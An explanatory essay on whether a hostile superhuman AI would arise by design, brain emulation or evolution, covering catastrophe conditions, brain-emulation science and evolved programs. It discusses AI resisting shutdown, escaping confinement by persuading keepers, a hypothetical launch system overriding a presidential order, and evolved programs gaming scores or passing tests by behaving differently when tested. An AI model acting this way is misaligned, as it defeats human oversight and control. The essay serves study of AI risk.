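# Three routes to a hostile superhuman AI, and why critics doubt the designed one

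## What does it mean for a hostile superhuman AI to be designed, emulated or evolved?

A superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) is a system that outperforms the best humans across most kinds of thinking. The statistician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965, and writers still disagree about whether it would be dangerous. Much of the disagreement depends on how the machine would be made. People might design one for a purpose, as they design an autopilot. They might emulate one by copying a human brain and running the copy as software. Or they might evolve one by varying a population of programs and keeping those that do best or copy themselves most.

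Critics of AI doom, the view that such a system could wipe out or subjugate humanity, often find the designed machine the least frightening of the three. They argue that a copied brain might bring human greed and anger with it, and an evolved program might have a drive to survive, but a designed machine does the job people built it for. One contributor to Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers, claimed that built AI systems "will happily perform the functions we set them up to enact", that any failures will be human failures, and that only real evolution could produce a mind alien enough to take over the planet. In Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), a psychologist compared AI to the dog, which people bred to serve them. On this account, aggression is a complex adaptation that takes thousands or millions of years to form, and intelligence does not automatically produce it.

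If that is right, the fear that a designed AI will turn hostile is the least justified of the three. Whether it is right depends on what "designed" means and on what would have to go wrong.

### The basic terms

A specialised system (or narrow AI), such as a chess engine or an autopilot, does one task. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in some environment to reach a goal. A system can be general or an agent without being both. A chess engine is an agent because it picks its moves in order to win, though it acts only on the board, while a model that only answers questions can cover every subject without being an agent.

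An objective is the quantity that engineers set a system's training or search to increase, such as the score in a game. It may differ from what the engineers intended, and much of the dispute over designed AI is about that difference.

A hostile AI acts against human survival or human control. It may do so from ill will or from indifference, because people stand in the way of some other goal. The standard example of indifference is an AI imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that makes paperclips. In a Scientific American column's retelling, the AI runs out of raw materials and turns to whatever atoms are within reach, including those in people. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a less fanciful example in *The Singularity* (2010). He thought humans could not expect to survive in the long run under a very powerful AI that valued scientific progress and was neutral about whether humans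 exist.

### Where the three routes come from

The three-way division has no agreed author, and published lists divide the possibilities differently. *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (Raza, 2015), another essay for Edge, comes close to it. Raza names two ways of making an AI: writing programs for particular tasks and joining them into one intelligence, or working out how the brain functions and reproducing its structure in silicon. He argues that neither would give the machine purposes of its own, and that only a fully Darwinian process could. Raza therefore covers all three routes, but he is more sceptical than critics who worry about copied brains. He thinks even a reproduced brain would end up with whatever values people chose for it, because an AI would need very different things from its surroundings than a human body does.

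Chalmers drew up his list while asking whether people will ever build an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He called such a system AI+, which is close to what this report calls superhuman AI. He gave two arguments that human-level AI is possible. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. These arguments suggest two methods, emulation and evolution. Chalmers added direct programming and machine learning, then asked whether each of the four methods is "extendible".

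| Method | What people do | Extendible, in Chalmers's judgement? | Place in the three-way division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Simulate a brain neuron by neuron | Not obviously | Emulated |
| Artificial evolution | Vary a population of AIs and select among them | Likely | Evolved |
| Direct programming | Write the program from scratch, perhaps with a database of world knowledge | Likely | Designed |
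| Machine learning | Build an initial system and a learning algorithm, then expose it to a suitable environment | Likely | Disputed |

A method is extendible if people can easily improve it and the improvement yields a more intelligent system. Chalmers uses this property to argue from human-level AI to AI+. If an extendible method produces a human-level AI, people will soon be able to improve the method and build something smarter. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because, as Chalmers points out, improving the process of conception does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Emulated brains might hasten the arrival of AI+ by running on faster hardware, working in large clusters or being modified, but Chalmers concludes that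 some other method would have to supplement emulation, which would make a superhuman emulation partly copied and partly engineered.

Of the four methods, Chalmers doubted only direct programming. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, he called simulated evolution the most plausible method. Rationally Speaking (2009), a philosophy blog, objected that his talk had blurred the differences between natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. The objection has some force, because "evolved AI" covers both what a breeder selects for and what survives unaided, and these can be very different.

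Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a reader's summary, he thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to succeed and that improving biological cognition could produce only a weak form of superintelligence on its own, though cleverer people could then speed up work on AI and emulation. The book includes both design and evolution under artificial intelligence.

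Bostrom did separate them in an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, which gives a different list of five. In three of them, AI might come from principles borrowed from the brain, mathematics worked out from first principles, or brute computing force with genetic algorithms (programs that search by variation and selection). The other two are emulation and the enhancement of humans. Bostrom thought that enhancing humans first was perhaps the most attractive path. He preferred mathematics to borrowing from the brain because it would be more likely to make programmers understand what they were doing, and he considered brute force undesirable because it could more easily succeed without full understanding. He was judging these routes to AI by whether people know what they have built, rather than by whether they chose the machine's purpose, as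 the critics do.

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) sorted dangerous AI by cause and timing rather than by how it was built. His matrix has two rows, for systems that become dangerous before or after deployment, and four columns for the cause: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, meaning through changes the system makes to itself. A copied human brain falls under "by mistake", before deployment, because well-meaning people might upload someone unvetted and amplify that person's greed and envy along with the intelligence. An AI that grows by improving itself falls under "independently". Designed AI fits several cells. Its makers may have meant harm or left a bug in the code, or a hacker may later flip one sign in the formula that scores its results, so that a system for curing cancer tries to cause as much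 of it as possible. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used the matrix as the starting framework for its taxonomy of causes.

The three-way division makes it easy to miss one case that stands out in the matrix, a designed machine that does its job perfectly when the job is to hurt people. Yampolskiy considered an AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, and he pointed out that critics who dismiss unintended side effects have not addressed it. Raza did consider robot weapons, but he wrote that they would carry out their makers' intentions and so threaten humanity at large no more than other weapons already do. His argument is about whether the weapon has a will of its own, and it is much less persuasive for a weapon that can outthink everyone it is used against.

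### Two senses of "designed"

A "designed" AI can mean one whose rules programmers wrote by hand, which Chalmers calls direct programming, or one that people built for a purpose they chose, by whatever method. "Designed AI" is best kept for the second, broader sense and "hand-written AI" for the first, because people can easily build an AI for a chosen purpose without writing its rules by hand.

In machine learning, engineers choose a purpose, an objective and a learning algorithm, and training determines the rest of the system. Chalmers pointed out that programmers can in effect set the values of a hand-written AI that follows decision theory by setting its utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes. With learning or evolution, no one directly controls the final state. People can influence the system's values only by choosing the starting point and the algorithm, and by rewarding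 or selecting certain kinds of action.

Learning therefore fits the three-way division badly. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the science fiction writer and scientist David Brin puts neural networks in the same category as evolution, along with systems that improve by trial, error and reward. His leading example is AlphaGo, the program that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go. He describes the logic-based approach as the most tightly supervised of his six, with human designers shaping every part. By this account, AlphaGo has the purpose of a designed system but was made by a method closer to evolution. Today's large language models are also products of machine learning, so they are just as hard to classify.

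The ambiguity matters because some of the critics' reassurance depends on the narrow sense of "designed". Raza says that people could simply program values into an AI and make it unable to change certain basic imperatives. That plan is at least coherent for a hand-written system. But nobody writes values into a trained system, so the critic needs something like the argument in Quillette that even when people let an AI evolve, they decide what counts as adaptive, as they did with dogs. This guarantee is weaker because a breeder selects animals by how they behave, and an engineer who rewards good behaviour in training does much the same. Such selection may well produce a docile machine, but the critic has to show that it does so reliably, including in situations that never came up in training.

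### Four conditions for a catastrophe

People arguing about AI doom often slide from one objection to another, and some have tried to prevent this by breaking the danger into parts. Chalmers set out his premises formally so that opponents could see which one they needed to deny. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published a similar challenge from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, who listed the statements in his argument and asked which of them Caplan rejected. The first was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Caplan replied in *So Far* that he agreed AIs are not "automatically nice".

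The designed route can be broken up in the same way. For a designed AI to bring about a catastrophe through hostility, four conditions have to hold together:

1. It has a motive that leads it to harm people, whether from ill will or from indifference.
2. It is general enough to act on that motive outside its original task.
3. It has the power to do serious damage.
4. People fail to stop it.

The route mainly affects an AI's motives and the range of its abilities. A faithful copy of a human brain would have human motives and a human range of abilities, so an argument about the emulated route can focus almost entirely on power and control. A designed AI may start with neither those motives nor that range. How powerful an AI is, and whether people could stop it, depend much more on what it can do and what people have connected it to than on how it originated.

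Most of the critics' arguments concern motive. They include Raza's claim that only evolution gives a creature its own purposes, and the dog comparison. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argue, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired a survival instinct. All three arguments are directed at ill will or a wish to dominate, and are less effective against indifference. The paperclip maker needs no anger or inherited instinct, only a goal that leaves people out. To rule out motive entirely, a critic must also show that designed systems will not end up with goals of that sort.

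**Generality.** A writer in Cosmos' *Dark intentions* says that a dangerous AI would need both bad intentions and the competence to act on them outside its narrow world. The writer's example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go at champion level in three days but will never do anything except play the games people train it for. The Edge contributor likewise describes AI agents as working in narrow domains. *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an argument that would apply even to quite general systems. It says that developers remove the flaws that hurt a system's performance in its own field and leave the others, so an AI is likely to be flawed at anything it was not built for, including conquering the planet. The essay concedes that developers might train an AI in several of the skills that conquest requires, such as strategic planning and getting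 people to do what it wants, so the strength of the argument depends on what companies choose to train.

**Power to act.** A critic can accept that an AI would be hostile and still deny that it would win. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) holds that agency, computing speed and original imagination can exist separately. If machines without agency can supply the speed and imagination, people can use those machines too, and a rebel AI has no natural advantage. This conclusion also requires that people have machines as good as the rebel's and use them in time. *The bullseye framework* is also relevant to power, since an AI that is bad at conquest will probably lose.

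Switching off a hostile AI is a good safeguard if the system is weak, but a doubtful one if it is superhuman. The Edge contributor expects that when a program grows too tangled for anyone to understand, people can switch it off and write a more elegant one. Yampolskiy expects that a system will try to protect itself from modification or shutdown unless its makers have explicitly built it not to. Chalmers thought it worthwhile to confine early AIs to a simulated world and study them there, but he judged that an AI far more intelligent than humans would get out if it wanted to, because it could work out what to say to its keepers.

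The comparison with autopilots does not fit neatly under any of the four. *Will AI spell the end of humanity?*, an article in The Conversation, imagines an AI in charge of nuclear missiles that mistakes a reactor meltdown for an attack. The president orders it to stand down, but the system takes the president's shaky voice as a sign of coercion and launches. The article treats this as human incompetence, no different from an autopilot malfunction that brings down a jumbo jet. It is fair to say that the system has no ill will, but it has the power to act and people fail to stop it, so the catastrophe happens without an evil machine. The example also shows that malfunction and indifference can be hard to tell apart, since the system overrides a human order in pursuit of its task.

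All four conditions must hold for a catastrophe, so a critic only needs to show that one of them fails. The probability of catastrophe is the probability of a harmful motive, multiplied by the probability of each further condition given the ones already met. If each were one half, for illustration, the result would be one in sixteen. But a more general system is likely to have more ways to gain power and evade a shutdown, so the later conditions are easier to meet once a system is general. Multiplying four separately guessed numbers would ignore this dependence and understate the danger. The dependence also limits what anyone can infer from a chess engine that has never harmed anyone. The engine lacks generality, power and a harmful motive, so nobody can tell from its record which of the three absences kept people safe.

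## Could a copied human brain become a hostile superhuman AI?

A faithful copy of a human brain would start with human motives and abilities. It is unclear whether anyone can make such a copy, or how a copy of an ordinary person could become superhuman.

### How people would copy a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a technical roadmap for scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. In their terms, a simulation reproduces only the outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writing but would probably make up any childhood memory the diary left out.

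The usual proposal has four steps:

1. **Preserve and scan the brain.** Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. **Trace the wiring.** Software follows each neuron, or nerve cell, from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the points where neurons pass signals to one another. People then correct the software's mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
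3. **Give every part a working model.** One of the simplest models of a neuron adds up incoming current, lets some of it leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Each synapse needs a strength and, if the copy is to learn, a rule for how that strength changes.
4. **Run the model.** A computer updates all the parts many times a second, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

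Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also describes tiny robots that gradually learn to imitate neurons and replace them one by one, and a harmless scan that would leave the original person alive. He saw no technology that would soon make such a scan possible.

Nobody knows how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from broad modules of thought down to quantum interactions. Most experts at their 2007 workshop expected the model to need a level between 4 and 6. The table gives their estimates for running one human brain in real time. The years are the earliest in which $1 million would buy enough processing power, first on the trend for supercomputers and then on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

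| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of chemicals | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
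| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

Emulating a brain at level 5 instead of level 4 takes about the same memory but ten thousand times the processing, so the choice of level matters more than any ordinary error in forecasting computer prices. The plan also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level, finer details stop affecting the larger behaviour. A computer's logic, for example, does not depend on the exact currents in its circuits. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level above the smallest.

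### Why a copy might turn on people

LeCun and Zador argue that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve, but the human brain did. A copy good enough to keep a person's memories and skills would presumably keep that person's fear, ambition and resentment too. These motives have a physical basis that a copy could reproduce. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used light to control neurons and found a population of cells in mice that drives aggression against intruders.

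Unlike most of the critics, Raza thinks people could choose the values of even a copied brain. But a faithful copy already has values, and its makers may not know how to change them. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people could know every component of a brain and how the components interact without understanding how they produce intelligence. The makers could therefore run a copied brain without knowing which connections to change to remove a grudge, for example.

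Yampolskiy thinks that uploading an unvetted person would most likely amplify that person's vices. He cites Lord Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt, and he has the same worry about people who enhance their own intelligence with computer parts. The maxim also makes vetting less reassuring, because it implies that power can corrupt people who were decent before they had it. But a maxim is weak evidence for "most likely". Most people feel greed and envy without ever trying to subjugate anyone, although very few of them have had the power to do so.

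A copy might also have grievances that the original never had. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose brain survives the scan, leaving a biological Dave and a digital one. He finds it natural to say that the biological Dave keeps the rights to Dave's possessions and friends, though the digital Dave would remember having them too. Sandberg and Bostrom add that an emulated person might find a crude virtual environment confining or short of stimulation. Vetting the original person would not show how the copy would react to losing that life or to living in such an environment.

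Philosophers dispute whether the copy would be conscious, but the danger does not depend on the answer. Chalmers argues that if each artificial part perfectly imitates the neuron it replaces, the whole system will act as the original brain would have. An unconscious copy of a vengeful person would then behave as vengefully as a conscious one.

The economist Robin Hanson forecasts a much more peaceful society of emulated people, or "ems", in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). His ems keep human motives, but they spend most of their lives working, and their ambition leads them mainly to compete for work. Since copying an em is cheap, employers make many copies of the most productive people, and competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running the hardware. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living by working and depend on returns from what they own.

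Hanson's forecast shows that human motives need not produce a revolt. But he assumes a large population of ems with differing interests, and institutions strong enough to protect property. His forecast applies less well if one laboratory makes the first copy and then runs thousands of duplicates, all with the same grudge. Ems on subsistence wages might also question why much slower humans should live off investments.

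Other people hope that copying could make AI safer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, examines using emulations to multiply the thinking of trusted people during a critical period. Both this hope and Yampolskiy's fear depend on the copy keeping the original's character, so much depends on whom people copy and how far power would change that person.

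### How an ordinary mind could become superhuman

A perfect copy of an ordinary brain, running at normal speed, would be an ordinary mind, but speeding it up and duplicating it could give it an advantage. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain could fit a 40-year career into just over two weeks. A thousand copies at that speed would together do a million person-years of thinking in one calendar year. Copying would also reduce the need for training, because if one copy learned law or programming, every later duplicate of it would already know the subject.

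Speed helps less when the copy has to wait for the outside world. A one-day laboratory experiment would seem to the copy to last 1,000 days, or nearly three years, and a person's one-minute delay in answering a question would seem to last almost 17 hours. The advantage would be greatest in work done entirely on computers, such as writing software or breaking into other machines.

Chalmers's objection that better emulation does not make a smarter mind still applies. A thousand fast duplicates of one mediocre mathematician would get through far more work than the original, but they would all have the same blind spots. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers describes people loading a scanned brain into a computer and "then enhancing the resulting processes". Enhancement is a separate step, and it would probably require some of the understanding of intelligence that people don't need in order to copy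 a brain.

The objection is strong against a single copy of an average person but weaker against a group, because fast copies of leading physicists, lawyers, programmers and strategists could together count as superhuman even if none of them became any cleverer. Running them would take a great deal of hardware. A thousandfold speed-up multiplies every processing figure in the table by 1,000, which would take roughly another 11 or 19 years of progress on Sandberg and Bostrom's two price trends. The need for so much hardware would also make early copies easier to contain, since a mind that fills a supercomputer has few places to escape to.

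### Where the science stood in late 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed progress in five animals, four of which appear below. The fifth, the larval zebrafish, has about 100,000 neurons, and researchers are still correcting its wiring diagram.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Whole nervous system, with about ten datasets from different worms | Crawling and simple sensing in a simulated body |
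| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, with over 50 million synapses | Whole-brain model tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Regions of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, with about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses | Tests of computing scale, with estimated wiring |

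The fly is the most encouraging case. Correcting the FlyWire map of its brain took 33 person-years, and in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model of more than 127,000 simple neurons. They took the relative strength of each connection from the number of synapses and tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving cell. They activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons in the model and adjusted this number until a motor neuron that extends the feeding tube responded at about 80 per cent of its maximum. The model then made correct predictions in 91 per cent of 164 experimental tests. Wiring evidently carries a lot of information about behaviour, but the tests concentrated on two well-studied circuits and the model had no body.

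The mapped cube of mouse brain is about 0.2 per cent of the whole, and by January 2025 people had checked only some 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that mapping the whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for human correction. Newer AI tools have cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so the estimate for correction may already be too high.

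The human sample is about 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and its first release included only 104 cells that people had fully checked. A whole human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. Mapping the larval zebrafish brain costs around $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and large mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

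Computer simulations have come closer to the scale of a human brain than brain maps have. A Chinese team led by Jianfeng Feng has simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so the mind in the speed-up example would need to run at least 65,000 times faster than this simulation did. The simulation also wasn't a copy of any particular person's brain, because the team estimated the connections from brain scans far too coarse to show single neurons.

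Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". This estimate is not independent of the 2025 survey, because a co-author of the survey works at the institute. The field's record is another reason for caution. The survey's lead researcher acknowledges on its website, the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025), that several goals of the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, proved harder to reach than expected.

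### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The roundworm shows why a wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. Scientists published the wiring of its 300 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet fully emulated them. Electron microscope images show which cells connect, but they reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how a cell responds. A still image also cannot show how a synapse will change as the animal learns. Researchers have activated neurons in living worms and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some chemical messengers, called neuropeptides, travel outside the synapses, and the worm has more types of neuropeptide than it has neurons.

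Researchers can infer some of the missing information. In the mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Checking such inferences across a whole brain is much harder, because no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail, even in the worm.

The gaps matter especially for motives. Dopamine and serotonin help to regulate motivation and mood, but Shiu's fly model treated the neurons that release them as ordinary excitatory cells. Isolation can make living flies more aggressive, and hunger changes the temperature they prefer, and neither effect requires new wiring. A human copy that reproduced the connections but missed this chemistry might reason like the original person but want different things. Critics concede that a copied brain would have human motives, but their concession applies to a far more complete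 copy than anyone can now make.

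## Could a hostile AI evolve?

Evolving an AI requires a way to vary programs and a process that selects which ones survive, but not a map of a brain or a theory of how minds work. Simple programs evolved to exploit one another as early as 1990, so harmful behaviour can arise this way without anyone planning it. It is much less certain that evolution could produce a superhuman AI, or that the selection now acting on AI systems favours harm.

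### How programs evolve

A typical run goes as follows:

1. A programmer starts with a population of programs, often random ones.
2. The computer copies the programs with small random changes, called mutations, or mixes parts of two parents.
3. The computer runs each program and scores the result. Researchers call the scoring formula a fitness function.
4. The highest scorers become the parents of the next generation, and the computer deletes the rest.
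5. The computer repeats steps 2 to 4, often for thousands of generations.

A researcher evolving a robot's walk, for example, might score each control program by how far the robot gets before it falls. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding, because the researcher chooses a score that rewards what they want. Open-ended evolution has no such score. Programs compete for processor time or storage space, and those that manage to copy themselves make up the next generation. A person still builds the programs' environment, but nobody chooses which traits succeed in it.

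A small advantage in copying is enough for a trait to take over. Suppose 1,000 programs share a computer, which deletes programs at random to keep the total at 1,000. A mutation makes one program copy itself 5 per cent more often than the others, perhaps because it is shorter and so quicker to copy. The ratio of mutants to ordinary programs grows by 5 per cent each generation, so after *t* generations it is 1.05ᵗ to 999.

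| Generation | Mutants' share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 11.6% |
| 150 | 60.2% |
| 200 | 94.5% |
| 250 | 99.5% |

If a generation lasts an hour, the takeover is nearly complete in eleven days. These figures are averages for a mutant that gets established. By a standard approximation in population genetics, about nine in ten lone mutants with this advantage would die out by chance, though the same mutation may occur again. The takeover doesn't require anyone to want shorter programs or any program to want to spread. The arithmetic would be the same if a program gained its extra copies by ignoring some of the commands to delete it.

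### The argument from evolution, and its cost

Chalmers and others argue that people should be able to match what blind evolution achieved. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of this argument. The first is that evolution's success suggests intelligence is not extremely hard to produce, so engineers will probably manage it by some method. This supports designed AI as much as evolved AI. The second, which is specifically about the evolved route, is that people could rerun evolution on fast enough computers. Its weak point is the amount of computing needed.

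Shulman and Bostrom estimated the amount by counting neurons, since a test of a creature's intelligence would probably involve simulating its brain. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is a generous assumption, that would make 10²⁴ neurons, and a further factor of ten covers other animals. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing multiplies the work by 10⁹. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about one operation in models that treat many neurons as a group, 1,000 in a very simple model of a single neuron, and up to about 10¹⁰ in the most detailed models. The extremes are therefore:

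- 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ operations per second
- 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second

The published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end follows from the inputs, but the lower end should apparently be a thousand times higher. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, and a century at that pace would bring the supercomputer to about 10³¹, the bottom of the published range. The fastest machines have since passed 10¹⁸.

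Engineers could skip much of this work. Much of natural selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Selection often worked against cleverer animals because their brains used more energy or took longer to mature, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Engineers could also test programs in simple artificial worlds, without simulating a whole brain for its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such shortcuts would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. The largest reduction would bring the highest estimate down to 10¹⁹, within about a factor of ten of today's fastest machines, but the smallest would leave it at 10³⁹, far beyond any machine now in prospect.

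The argument also assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every intelligent observer would live on a planet where it had evolved. We therefore can't tell from its evolution on Earth whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from everyone who exists. She was certain to be in those rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails.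 On the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence for tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people. This cancels the first effect, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does would have vastly more observers. Some people find this suspicious because it settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is not evidence either way, so researchers have to look at traits that observers would not necessarily find on their planet.

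The best such evidence comes from intelligent animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses and crows each evolved memory and tool use separately from the ancestors of humans, which makes it less likely that those abilities were the main obstacle to evolving intelligence. But the worm already had neurons, which evolved only once on Earth and may have been the step that required luck. No other line has produced a mind at the human level, either. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

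All this is about evolving a mind from scratch. Researchers can now start with a trained language model and evolve the instructions or code around it, which avoids most of the computation. The model already provides the intelligence, so selection only has to change how the system uses it.

### What programs have evolved to do

Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built in 1990, is an early example of open-ended evolution in a computer. Its organisms were programs that copied themselves, with errors, while the system removed the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes. Ray expected to spend years adjusting it, but according to Lehman and colleagues, it produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing. Parasites lost their own copying code and ran their neighbours' code instead, which made them shorter and so less work to copy. Other programs became immune, some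 parasites overcame the immunity, and "hyper-parasites" took over the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

Tierra is good evidence that copying errors and scarce resources are enough to produce exploitation, without malice or planning. But people had nothing that Tierra's programs could use, so it is poor evidence that the exploiters would attack people.

When people do set a score, evolution often produces something that scores well but doesn't do what the score was meant to reward. AI researchers call this specification gaming. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each repair by how many tests it passes. Given a broken sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, one program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the faulty test then gave it and its competitors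 perfect marks.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered a case closer to the fear of a hostile AI when he tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. After Ofria made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, some organisms performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance. He succeeded by comparing each organism with its ancestors while it was running and removing any that copied faster.

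The organisms got past the test because Ofria removed only those he could catch, and the rest reproduced. They were far too simple to know about the test.

Evolved systems can also use resources that their makers have overlooked. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex. They tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal, by selecting the transistor arrangements whose output came closest to such a signal. The winning arrangement gave a steady signal but contained no oscillator. It was picking up faint radio waves from nearby computers, using the tracks on the printed circuit board as an antenna, and amplifying them. The article treats this as a warning about machines that exploit technology their makers never thought to protect. But the circuit did the computers no harm,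 and a system would have to be much more capable to be frightening. The experiment is better evidence that a successful evolved system can be very hard to understand. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that told two signals apart perfectly after 5,000 generations, but it worked only at his laboratory's temperature, and it got worse when he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit.

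Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for their surprise, so the collection cannot show how often evolution goes wrong. In many of the stories, the researchers noticed the trick, changed the score or the simulator, and tried again, which is reassuring about systems whose failures are obvious and harmless.

### Are companies breeding AIs or letting them run wild?

Some writers think that market competition is already selecting among AI systems, as scarce processor time did among Tierra's programs. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that evolution needs only three conditions and that AI will meet them all: systems differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread more than others. Companies under pressure from rivals will adopt whatever works best. An agent with the instruction "don't get caught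 breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so its owner may outcompete rivals. An AI that has become essential to a firm's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that staff can easily switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any intentions.

He supports the argument with the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts. The first is the effect of selection, in which some variants leave more copies than others. The second is the effect of changes made between one version and the next. The equation applies to software as well as to animals, but it does not determine which part is larger. If engineers retrain a model to be more honest before releasing the next version, that change belongs to the second part and could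 outweigh market selection.

Hendrycks describes web browsers evolving as users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, which was faster and more compatible. This example fits his critics' view better than his own, because browsers spread by satisfying their users, not by subjugating people.

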